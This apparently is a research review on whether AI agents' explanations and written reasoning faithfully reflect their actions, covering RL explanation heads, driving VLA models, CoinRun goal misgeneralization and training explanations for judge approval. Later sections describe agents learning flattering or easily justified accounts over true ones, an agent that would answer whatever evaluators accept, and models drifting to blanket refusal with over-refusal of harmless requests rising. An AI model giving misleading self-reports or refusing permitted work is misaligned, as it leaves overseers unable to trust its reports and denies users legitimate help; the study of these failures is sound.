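The agent's memory feeds several heads, one of which chooses actions. Another, the explanation head, is a small language network that turns the memory's output into a sentence. During training, the policy learns from reward, while the explanation head learns to predict the correct sentence, which the environment supplies. When the agent is next to an object, the sentence describes it, for example "This is a red horizontal-striped triangle in-the-corner". After the agent has chosen, the sentence states whether the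 choice was correct and why, for example "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped".

In a harder task, the agent has a wand that can change an object's colour, shape or texture. Only one of these dimensions earns reward in each episode, and the agent has three trials to find out which. It must then pick the object that is unique in that dimension. Choosing at random among the four objects would be right 25% of the time.

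| Task | Trained with explanations | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, 2D | 91.3% | 61.9% |
| Odd one out, 3D | 92.7% | 29.5% |
| Wand, easy version | 96.9% | 24.0% |
| Wand, hard version | 90.5% | 24.6% |

These gains depended on the content of the sentences. Sentences picked at random from any possible room didn't help. Sentences that fitted the room but were chosen regardless of what the agent was doing led to slower learning in the 2D task and none in the wand task. Training the agent to reconstruct the whole image, which contains far more information than a sentence, was not enough either.

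Lampinen and colleagues also tried giving the agent the sentences as input. This didn't help, and it hurt performance when the agent also had to predict them, probably because it could copy the sentences without learning about the objects. The benefit seems to come from having to predict the sentences. Without explanations, the 2D agents learned to use position and, to some extent, colour, but hardly learned shape and texture. Predicting the sentences trained the memory to record those harder features, which the policy could then use.

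So the explanation loss, the head's error in predicting the words, shaped the agent. But a program wrote the sentences from the objects' true features and the rules of the task, without using information about why the agent made its choice. An agent that picked the striped object by luck would have received the same "Correct because" sentence. That sentence also comes after the choice, when the reward is already in the agent's memory.

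In the experiment where the right object stood out in colour, shape and texture at once, agents trained without explanations later chose the object with the unique texture only 15.4% of the time. Agents trained on sentences about texture chose it 86.2% of the time, so the sentences had changed what the agents based their choices on. In the remaining roughly 14% of tests, the choice depended on something else. The explanation head had been trained only to produce sentences about texture, so it would probably have given the wrong reason in those tests.

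### Reasoning written before a trajectory

In the language version of Causal Self-Talk, the agent received its own sentence as an input. Many recent driving models have a similar connection. These vision-language-action models take in camera images and text, and many of them write out some reasoning before they produce a trajectory, the list of positions the car should pass through over the next few seconds. The text might be "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk". If o is the observation, z the text and a the trajectory, the model works in two steps:

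π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) × π(a | z, o)

The second step takes the text as input, so the text can affect that step's output. But the step also takes the observation from which the model produced the text. The model may therefore not need the text much, just as an agent that still has its memory may not need its own report.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. Their strictest definition of faithfulness allows the observation to affect the action only through the text. Under this definition, if someone changes "lane keeping" to "turn right", the car must turn right, whatever the image shows. This is probably too strict for a real car, since a sentence can't give the exact position of every kerb. It is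 more reasonable to require that the text control the part of the plan it is meant to explain.

On their definition, agreement between text and trajectory is necessary for faithfulness but, as with a decoder, it isn't sufficient.

### Training a driver without the reasoning

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested whether reasoning helps a driving model plan. They built DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 examples from recordings of real driving, covering 61 kinds of situation. Each example contains camera images and text giving the car's current motion, its positions over the past three seconds and a navigation target. The model has to write its reasoning and then a trajectory for the next three seconds.

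GPT-4.1 wrote most of the reasoning for the training examples. For the driving decision, the researchers showed it the path the human driver went on to take and told it to explain that path without revealing that it knew the future. Reviewers sent back only two of the 5,000 examples they checked. The text fitted the driving very well, but GPT-4.1 wrote it to justify a decision it had already been shown.

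The researchers then trained several versions of a model on these examples, leaving out different parts. The open-loop score compares the planned path with the human driver's. For the closed-loop score, the model drives in a simulator where the other traffic doesn't react to it. Both scores are out of 100, and the last column shows the average distance from the driver's path.

| What the model had in training | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Average error |
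|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 92.56 | 92.38 | 0.33 m |
| No reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 | 0.33 m |
| No reasoning or images | 92.92 | 92.54 | 0.32 m |
| No past positions | 82.82 | 87.93 | 0.78 m |
| No past positions or current motion | 57.70 | 81.32 | 2.04 m |
| No vehicle or navigation data | 54.56 | 79.19 | 2.26 m |

Removing the reasoning, or both the reasoning and the images, made almost no difference to the model's open-loop score. Removing the vehicle and navigation data lowered the score by 38 points, even though the model still had its camera images and wrote out its reasoning. A model that plans this well without images is mostly extending the car's recent movement, so the result reflects the benchmark as well as the model.

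Song and colleagues next used a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model produces several answers to the same example, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Training rewarded accurate positions, accurate speeds and the correct format. The open-loop score of the model that already wrote reasoning barely changed, at 92.25. A model trained by GRPO alone scored 77.84, but only 27.84 without vehicle or navigation data, so this training didn't make up for the missing data either.

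From these results, the researchers propose the reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis, that the model plans mainly from the vehicle and navigation data and its reasoning is a by-product. They also measured attention, the weight the network gives to each part of its input. While the model wrote the trajectory, the final layer gave 27% of its attention to the vehicle and navigation data, 19% to the reasoning and 2% to the images. This is weak support for the hypothesis because attention doesn't measure how much an input changes the output. The reasoning also received a substantial share, and in the earlier layers it received more than the vehicle and navigation data.

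A more direct test changed the text input of a trained model by adding a sideways velocity equal to a tenth of the car's speed. This moved the end of the planned path by 8.71 metres. In one example, the car was waiting at a red light with pedestrians nearby. The model's reasoning was still that the car should stay where it was, but the planned trajectory swerved sideways. The vehicle data can override the reasoning, but the reasoning might still affect the trajectory when the two agree.

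### Two different questions about reasoning

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, criticize the use of these training comparisons as evidence about whether a model's reasoning causes its actions. The comparisons are between two different models, one trained with reasoning and one without. If they plan equally well, learning to reason didn't help, but the first model may still compute its trajectory from what it wrote, while the second may have learned another way to reach the same plan.

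The inference also fails in the other direction for the odd-one-out agents. Training them with explanations raised their score in the 3D task from 29.5% to 92.7%, even though the policy never takes the explanation head's sentence as input. Comparing agents trained with and without explanations would therefore wrongly suggest that the sentences drive the actions. To test whether one trajectory depended on one piece of text, researchers have to change the text while keeping the model and the scene fixed.

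In a later version of their study, Song and colleagues added an experiment that paired the vehicle and navigation data with images of completely different scenes, and the models still got high planning scores. This is further evidence that the models make little use of the images, but it doesn't address the criticism, because the researchers didn't edit the reasoning. The open-loop score would also be a coarse measure of such an edit's effect. A three-second plan counts as a miss only if some point is more than 6 metres from the driver's path, and average errors lower the score only above 8 metres. Many paths could therefore move by a metre or two without changing the score.

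### Changing the text in a finished model

Manalu and colleagues measured how far the path moved. They tested four driving models:

- AutoVLA writes several steps of reasoning and then produces the trajectory as a continuation of the text.
- ORION answers a series of questions about the scene, and its planner receives an internal summary instead of the words themselves.
- Alpamayo-R1 writes one sentence that gives a cause and a decision, and a separate module draws the trajectory.
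- Alpamayo-1.5 has the same design as Alpamayo-R1 but also went through reinforcement learning.

The researchers edited each model's own reasoning in five ways. They deleted it, replaced it with meaningless filler, inserted the decision from another scene, had a language model rewrite the decision, or negated it with a template. For example, "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" might become "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side".

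A model may react to any change of wording, so they also paraphrased the reasoning and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase. The table gives the average distance in metres between the original and new paths after this subtraction. For comparison, the last column shows how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The tests covered 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 from the PhysicalAI-AV dataset.

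| Model and dataset | Deleted | Filler | Other scene's decision | Rewritten decision | Negated decision | Blank cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
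| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION much more than changing its meaning did. For ORION, rewriting the decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. These models seem to need some text in the usual place, perhaps because they never had to plan without it in training, but the text's content has little influence on where the car goes.

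Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Deleting its sentence changed the path no more than paraphrasing it did, so the model can plan well without one. But a sentence with the wrong decision moved the path by 0.48 to 0.64 metres on average. Manalu and colleagues describe the link as weak because the largest of these effects was only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a demanding comparison, since the rewritten decision still moved the end of the path by 2.1 metres, which could easily matter on a real road.

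These distances also don't measure direction, so a car that moved left when the new text called for moving right would score as highly as one that moved right. The researchers therefore looked at unedited outputs in which the text specified going left or right, and checked on which side the planned path ended.

| Model and dataset | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) |
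| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) |

By this measure, AutoVLA has high correlational faithfulness and low causal faithfulness. Its text and its path usually agree, probably because both depend on the same inputs, which include a driving instruction. Alpamayo-1.5's path depends more on the meaning of its text, but the direction it states predicts which side the path ends on no better than chance.

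The Alpamayo result may be partly due to how the researchers measured direction. Alpamayo's sentences often describe a small nudge within a lane. On a road that bends to the right, a car can nudge left and still finish to the right of where it started. AutoVLA's left and right paths typically ended about 7 metres apart, so its sentences probably described real turns, which are easier to classify. Measuring the path relative to the centre of the lane would be a fairer test.

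Of the two Alpamayo models, the one trained with reinforcement learning reacted more strongly to all three changes of meaning, but its stated directions were no more accurate. Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes, with a person judging whether each explanation fitted the image. The later version often planned a more accurate path even when its explanation was no better, or worse, so better driving is not evidence that the explanations have improved.

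### Removing the object that the text mentions

Manalu and colleagues also took objects that a model had named as reasons, such as a stopped truck, erased each object and its shadow from every camera frame, and ran the model again. They did this for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA.

The new reasoning never treated the missing object as still present, so the text depended on the image. The path didn't always change to match the reasoning. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first planned to nudge right because of a truck. With the truck gone, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed about the same. The researchers give examples of such mismatches but no rate, so it isn't clear how common they are.

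Even if the text and the path had always changed together, this test wouldn't show that one depended on the other, because the new image could have changed each separately. The test is better suited to checking the stated reason. If the car moved right because of the truck, removing the truck should usually change the path, whether or not the model used the sentence.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) changed the scene in words instead. They asked driving models to plan as if, for example, a green light had been red, and compared the planned paths with reference paths for the changed scene. Most models either over-reacted or kept to the path they had planned for the original scene. Across models, accuracy in answering questions about causes did not correlate significantly with accuracy in planning these paths.

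### Why the same model can pass and fail

Research on DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm, suggests that how much a model depends on its written reasoning varies with the task. In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), the arm succeeded 93.0% of the time with its reasoning and 92.7% with the reasoning left empty. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reports that removing the reasoning changed many of the arm's actions, but editing its claims did not shift the actions in the intended direction. Yet when Trinh, Azam and colleagues gave the arm a wrong instruction in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), supplying the correct reasoning restored 47.8 percentage points of its success rate.

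In that last test, the camera image was compatible with ten different goals, and only the reasoning still specified the right one. The text mattered because it contained information the model couldn't get elsewhere. The blank-memory test of Causal Self-Talk works for the same reason. A driving model already has its cameras, speed and route, so it seldom depends on its own text for information. We therefore can't assume that a strong result on the robot arm applies to driving.

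### Text beside or after the action

A model's text can appear before its action without influencing it. Manalu and colleagues left OmniDrive, another driving model that produces language, out of their tests because its planning head doesn't take the reasoning as input. Its text may appear before the trajectory but can't change it, just as the odd-one-out agents' sentences couldn't change their choices.

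For such models, editing the text can have only one result. The small effects in AutoVLA are more informative because a different network with the same connections could have followed the edited text. They show what this model learned to do with its reasoning in the scenes the researchers tested.

Text written after the action can draw on evidence from the whole episode. *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (Admoni, 2026) describes a method in which a language model reads an agent's recorded experience and summarizes the agent's strategy, including its typical failures. Users strongly preferred these summaries to demonstrations of the agent's behaviour. Admoni warns that more abstract and fluent summaries are harder to check for faithfulness. The delivery robot's records alone could not show whether it avoids stairs or the red carpet in front of them.

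## When the environment changes

Testing the robot in a building with stairs but no carpet would answer the question, but the robot could fall. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets in use. Policies often fail under such shifts. An explainer that agreed with the policy throughout training may also fail, possibly in a different way.

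### Why agreement can end

Training corrects the policy and the explainer only in states the agent visits. Suppose the delivery robot's actor has learned to turn away from red carpet, while a separate fall predictor has learned to recognise stairs. Red carpet and stairs appear together in every training building, so the robot turns whenever the predictor forecasts a fall, and neither network makes an error that training could correct. In a building with stairs but no carpet, the predictor still forecasts a fall, but the robot keeps driving towards the stairs.

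The actor and critic have different weights. They also have different targets, so they need different information. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. The actor needs information about whether the current part is defective, while the critic needs the number of parts left, which has no bearing on the current decision.

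They then trained agents on 16 video games with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common actor-critic algorithm. Compared with a network shared by the actor and critic, a separate critic network held 35% more information about which level the agent was in and 48% less about which action it had just taken. A separate actor network held 20% less about the level and 23% more about the action.

Giving the explainer the same target as the model is not enough either. *Faithful to What?* (2025) describes a simple linear model trained to copy a neural network that predicted Californian house prices. Both learned only from the middle 80% of incomes, where the network's error was 0.52 and the copy's was 0.72. For the richest tenth, the network's error rose to 0.93 and the copy's only to 0.84. Someone who judged the network by its copy would have underestimated the network's error for this group.

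Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an agent that reports its beliefs, even if all the feedback in training is correct. Training could instead produce an agent that gives whatever answer its evaluators would accept. As long as the evaluators are right, the two agents give the same answers and get the same feedback, so good answers in training cannot rule out the second agent. The theorem does not show that the second agent is likely.

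### The agent that ran past the coin

The clearest case of an actor and a critic learning different things comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The actor and the critic shared image-processing layers but had separate outputs.

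The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's output on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin, to find out what it had learned. The estimated value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Maps of the pixels that most affected the value highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, although the researchers acknowledge that the maps alone could not rule out some role for the coin.

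So far the actor and the critic seemed to have made the same mistake, since the agent ran to the end of the level and the critic gave that location a high value. To test whether they had learned the same thing, the researchers built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall and was lower on the other side. An agent that moved to where the critic's estimate was highest would have stopped before the wall or come back. Instead, the agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

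The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value touching the wall. They can learn different things even though the critic's estimates help to train the actor. In training, moving right brought the agent closer to the wall, which usually led to higher values, so the updates made the agent more likely to move right. The actor never needed to recognise the wall. No training level continued past the wall, so training could not correct the actor's behaviour there.

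A value-based explanation would have been that the agent moves right because the most valuable place is beside the wall. It would have fitted almost everything the agent did in training and most of what it did in the ordinary test levels, but it would have predicted that the agent would turn round after passing the wall. Someone who trusted it might put a fake wall in front of a pit, expecting the agent to stop there, and the agent would run straight through into the pit.

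The explanation would have been misleading even before the wall, where its predictions were right. The higher values the critic gave to walls help explain how the actor learned to move right, but the trained actor would have kept moving right whatever the critic's output.

### What later studies add

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, reproduced the agent's behaviour by testing a similar agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, against 55.50% for a simple program that always moved right and sometimes jumped. The agent probably ran into most of its coins by accident. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

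*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) examines what such an agent's network represents. Trinh and colleagues trained a second policy, in the new levels, to decide when an expert should take over. Given the game's picture, this policy called the expert 11.4% of the time with a coin present and never without one. Given only the agent's internal features, it called the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without. Trinh and colleagues suggest the features do not represent the coin at all. If so, an explanation head that reads those features could not report where the coin is, however well it was trained.

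More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score also helps. These results describe the agents' behavior and don't show whether the critics also learned to value the coin.

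The substitute goal an agent will learn is hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach particular objects in mazes, such as a red cross, and tested each one on 276 pairs of objects. In their tests, however, shape usually mattered more than colour. The choices were fairly consistent. A ranking based on some of the pairs predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the others.

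Many of their agents were trained on one object and then another, and these agents still favoured features of the first after the second stage. If an explainer were added at the second stage, with components named after the new reward, none of those names would describe that preference.

None of these studies repeated the test with the permeable wall. Work by Garcin and colleagues supports the finding that actors and critics learn different things, but the evidence that they can pursue different goals in CoinRun comes from only one experiment.

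### A component called "coin"

Reward decomposition would not have prevented the critic's mistake. Suppose the designers had split the reward into points for coins and penalties for hitting enemies, and had trained a separate predictor for each. The "coin" predictor would be named after the reward it predicts, but it would make its predictions from the picture, and in training every coin lies beside the right-hand wall. A predictor that measures the distance to the coin and one that measures the distance to the wall would make identical predictions on every training level, so training could not favour the one that measures the distance to the coin.

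In a new level, the agent might stand at the wall with the coin far behind it. A predictor that tracks the wall would forecast nearly 10 points from coins. The agent would receive none, because it never turns back. A chart of the components would still show a tall bar labelled "coin", and a person would naturally conclude that the agent was trying to get the coin.

This has in effect already happened in CoinRun. The coin is the only source of reward there, so the critic that Langosco and colleagues tested was trained to predict coin reward and nothing else, yet its output hardly changed when the coin was missing. Researchers could test any named component the same way, by moving the object it is named after, leaving everything else in place, and checking whether the prediction changes.

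Heat maps can mislead as well. In Pong, a policy can follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* shows heat maps for a Pong agent that highlight the ball and both paddles, which would also fit an agent that aims past its opponent. When the researchers hid the opponent, the agent could no longer return the ball. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes a PPO agent with the same weakness, which reached the maximum score in the ordinary game but moved down and missed the ball when the opponent was hidden.

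An explanation can also name the right objects and get their roles wrong. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze with twice as many chests as keys, where it needed keys to open chests and earned points only for chests. "It is collecting keys to open chests" would have been a good explanation during training. When the researchers tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, though half the keys were useless. A causal graph with an arrow from keys to chests would still describe the game correctly, but it would not explain why the agent collected the extra keys.

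### Four kinds of failure

An observer should look for different signs depending on which of the two models has failed. In the table, the robot enters buildings where carpets and handrails can appear without stairs.

| What fails | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the explainer | The robot crosses a safe hallway, but the report forecasts a fall because there is a handrail | The robot crosses as it should, and the forecast fall never happens |
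| The policy, and the report shows why | The robot avoids a harmless carpet, and the report gives the carpet as the reason | Removing the carpet changes the route |
| Both, in the same way | The robot avoids a harmless carpet, and the report forecasts a fall there | Someone steers the robot over the carpet, and it does not fall |
| Both, because they rely on different substitutes | The robot responds to carpets and the report to handrails | Moving the carpet changes only the route, and moving the handrail changes only the forecast |

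An explainer can fail even when the policy does not, because the explainer has learned from too narrow a range of situations. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, studied explainers that describe a language model's internal activity as a combination of learned directions. Unfamiliar text, such as text in another language, shifts that activity into directions the explainer has not learned. If the activity lay along a single line and that line turned by 30 degrees, an explainer fixed to the old line would capture only 75% of the activity's squared size (cos² 30°). Realigning the explainer with activity from the new text made its explanations more faithful. The language model stayed the same, so at least part of the fault lay in the explainer.

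A critic that cannot distinguish two levels can also be wrong even if the actor always chooses correctly. Suppose the same action is best in both levels, but one is worth 10 points and the other 2. The critic will predict a value in between, which is wrong for both. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) examines this kind of mismatch in agents that train on many levels at once.

Reports that expose a policy's flaw are the most useful. The explanations for the mirrored cart-pole and the unfamiliar Tug of War opponent did this by pointing to a reason that the policy weighted too little or too much. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a policy that is itself a small decision tree that a person can read. The agent had learned to reach a goal that was always in the top right corner, with lava always in the same place. The researchers could see from the tree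 that the policy would fail if these positions changed. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. After training on varied positions, it solved the new levels.

Agreement scores can't detect a mistake that the policy and the explainer share. In the ordinary CoinRun test levels, the agent ran towards the wall and the critic's estimate was highest there, so a score like the ones for influence predictors could have stayed high while the agent kept missing coins. Only the missing reward would have revealed the problem. The actor and the critic relied on different substitutes, but this became visible only in a level where "move right" and "touch the wall" required different actions.

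### Places the agent rarely visits

Even in the original building, an explainer can be unreliable in places the agent rarely visits. Suppose the robot spends one move in a thousand near the stairs, and the fall predictor is wrong there by 10 points. The squared error there is 100, but it adds only 0.1 to the average over all moves. The average error would still look small, although the predictor fails in the one place where someone is likely to want an explanation.

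As a policy improves, it often makes this worse by avoiding the states where it used to fail. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) describes a similar problem in agents that search ahead before they act. An agent that simply goes wherever its estimates are highest will visit a state it overestimates and correct the mistake, but one that searches ahead may never go there. The error then remains, and later updates can spread it to the estimates for other states.

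Frequency is also a poor guide to importance. When Pravetz removed the cluster that the Go policy used most, in 33.0% of positions, the policy's win rate fell by 9.4 percentage points. Removing another cluster, used in 15.4% of positions, cut the win rate from 100% to 51.8%. Researchers testing an explainer should therefore report its errors separately for rare and dangerous situations, and deliberately start some test runs in them.

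### Checks that can still work

Editing the report remains informative in a new environment because it directly tests the connection between the report and the action. The best evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) added noise to pictures of birds and then corrected the classifiers' estimates of concepts such as colour. With every concept corrected, a plain concept bottleneck was as accurate on noisy pictures as on clean ones. Models that let extra information bypass the concepts were significantly less accurate on the noisy pictures, because the noise had also corrupted that information.

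The evidence for reinforcement learning is thin. Pravetz edited clusters only in ordinary games. Roy and colleagues came closer to testing a changed environment when they shuffled the ducks' tags before every trial, but the building, the ducks and the tags were all familiar.

Comparing predictions with what happens next requires no access to the network. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) does this for an agent that drives through a roundabout among combinations of objects it had not seen in training. The agent's Q-values were about the same as in familiar situations, even in runs where it went on to fail. Comparing them with the rewards the agent received revealed the error.

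In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared ways of detecting faults such as noisy sensors and stuck motors in six environments, with ten policies in each. They scored each method by the chance that it rates a moment with a fault as more suspicious than one without, so guessing would score 0.5. Using a single model's error in predicting the next state scored 0.911. Using the disagreement among several such models, without checking what happened next, scored 0.864.

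However, errors tend to grow during an episode even when nothing is wrong, so a fair comparison matches each moment with the same moment of a fault-free run. When the same researchers did this in an earlier benchmark, *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), one detector's score dropped from 0.90 to 0.54. These detectors would probably also miss a moved coin, because the game's physics stays the same. Detecting the move requires predicting reward, and even a critic that correctly predicted no reward would not show that the actor had learned to move right.

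Disagreement among explainers has the advantage of giving a warning before anything happens. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) uses several Q-value estimates in this way and trains them to disagree in unfamiliar situations. If Q* is the true value, the average squared error of the estimates is

(average estimate − Q*)² + variance

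The critics' average squared error must therefore be large when their variance is high, but it can also be large when their variance is low. Suppose three critics' estimates for the wall are 9.8, 10 and 10.2, but the coin is elsewhere and the agent will receive nothing. The variance is about 0.03, while the average squared error is about 100. Critics trained on the same levels can easily share a mistake like this.

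The policy's own uncertainty did no better in CoinRun. Trinh and colleagues let the agent ask for help when it was unsure which action to take. It asked most often at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and it collected fewer coins than an agent that asked at random times.

A more promising approach is to look for explanations that fit the training data equally well but differ elsewhere. Armstrong and colleagues used images from 50 new levels, without any rewards, to find two possible rewards for CoinRun, one high at the coin and the other high at the right-hand end. A person could choose between them from one example of each, and an agent then trained on the chosen reward collected the coin in 71.7% of levels. These were hypotheses about the task, not the policy, and nobody seems to have tried the same method on explainers. For the original agent, "it moves right" and "it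 goes to the wall" would agree everywhere except beyond the wall, so a researcher should put the agent there to find out which is true.

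## When the explanation itself is optimized

An explainer can fail to match the policy because it was trained on too few situations. Training can also make the two diverge or agree by favouring whatever scores well, and the effect depends on which weights the explanation's score can change.

### Where the gradients go

Suppose the delivery robot's network has shared layers with weights θ, an action output with weights φ and an explanation head with weights ψ. Designers who train everything together minimise

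L = L_policy(θ, φ) + λ L_explanation(θ, ψ)

L_policy is low when the robot's actions earn a lot of reward, L_explanation is low when the head's output matches its labels, and λ sets how much the explanations count. Each set of weights gets its own gradient:

- Action output: ∇φ L_policy
- Explanation head: λ ∇ψ L_explanation
- Shared layers: ∇θ L_policy + λ ∇θ L_explanation

The explanation loss can reach the policy only through the shared layers, and a stop-gradient blocks it there. *Short-to-Long* (Che, Ivanovic and Pavone, 2026) uses stop-gradients between networks that predict value over different time horizons and pass features to each other. The receiving network's loss then has a gradient of exactly zero with respect to the sending network's weights. Removing the stop-gradients lowered the average final score on 57 Atari games by 0.10 from 1.06, where 1 is human performance. The same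 algebra applies to an explanation head, so with a stop-gradient in place, training the head can't change what the robot does. The head can still learn to say false things, because it learns to match its labels whether or not they are true of the robot.

Without the shield, the effect on the policy depends on the angle between the two gradients. Call them g_p and g_e. A small step of size η changes the policy loss by about

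−η (‖g_p‖² + λ g_p · g_e)

Suppose g_p is (1, 0) and g_e is (−2, 1), so their dot product is −2. With λ = 0.1 the bracket is 0.8, and the policy improves 20% more slowly than it would alone. With λ = 1 the bracket is −1, and the policy gets worse. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (2018) proposes ignoring the extra loss whenever the two gradients point more than 90 degrees apart. Actor and critic losses conflict in the same way when the two networks share layers. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, a dominant critic loss can leave those layers good for predicting value but poor for improving the policy.

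Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, found a way to share layers with less interference. Their program trains the policy for a while, then pauses to train the extra output with the loss

L_joint = L_extra + β KL(π_old, π)

The second term penalises any change in the action probabilities. They trained the extra output to predict value, though they note that any other loss could be used instead. The agents learned faster than ordinary PPO agents in nearly every game, but their performance suffered when the pauses came too often.

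The penalty preserves actions but not necessarily the reasons for them. If a building has red carpet in front of every staircase, training the head could switch the robot from responding to stairs to responding to carpet, or the reverse, without changing any of its actions there. An explanation loss can cause this kind of switch, since training on sentences about texture made the odd-one-out agents choose by texture. Training a head that shares layers with the policy can therefore make the explanations truer by changing the policy to fit them. It can instead add information to the shared layers that the policy ignores.

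### When the score becomes a reward

The third arrangement pays the agent for explanations that a judge likes. Let a be the action, z the explanation, R the task reward and S the judge's score. The agent now maximises the expected value of R + λS, and the gradient is

E[(R + λS) ∇log π(a)] + E[λS ∇log p(z | a)]

The judge's score is in both parts, so it affects the robot's actions through the first part as well as its explanations through the second. A stop-gradient between the head and the shared layers wouldn't prevent this, because the score reaches the policy as reward.

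Suppose one route earns the robot 60 points and the judge approves its explanation half the time, while another earns 55 points and gets approval 90% of the time. If approval adds 20 points, the first route averages 70 points and the second 73. The robot learns to take the worse route because it is easier to justify.

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trained the two parts separately. Its language model wrote rules describing how it handles sensitive requests, and answered such requests. A jury of language models scored whether each answer fitted the rule. The researchers tested the rules by having a different model predict refusals with and without them. A score of 0 means the rules didn't help, and 1 means they made the predictions perfect.

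Training only the explanations raised this score from −0.09 to 0.81. Training only the behaviour reduced the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from 15% to 0.5%, but the rules then scored −0.29, so they misled the predictor. It also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 1% to 10%. Training both gave a score of 0.66 and a success rate of 3.5% for attempts to get harmful answers. So a higher consistency score alone doesn't show whether the model describes itself better or has changed to fit what it said.

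A model can also be perfectly consistent in a trivial way, by refusing every request and reporting that it does. Pres and colleagues found that their models often drifted towards saying that they follow the principle "be safe" in every situation, which may be true but predicts almost nothing. To prevent this, they needed structured questions, extra rewards for engaging with requests and limits on how far the model could change. Even a precise rule that predicts when a model refuses can fail to identify why it refuses.

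### What a judge can't see

The jury at least compared the explanation with the behaviour. A judge who reads only the explanation has less to go on. Suppose the delivery robot took the long way because of red carpet. It can say so, or it can say that it was protecting the customer's parcel. The judge approves the true account 60% of the time and the flattering one 80% of the time. If the robot gives the true account with probability p, its expected approval is

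0.6p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.2p

This is highest when p is zero, so training for approval will tend to eliminate the true account. Even a judge that values honesty highly cannot tell from the text which account is honest. In the reward-trained version of Causal Self-Talk, by contrast, Roy and colleagues used a task in which faithful reports happened to increase reward.

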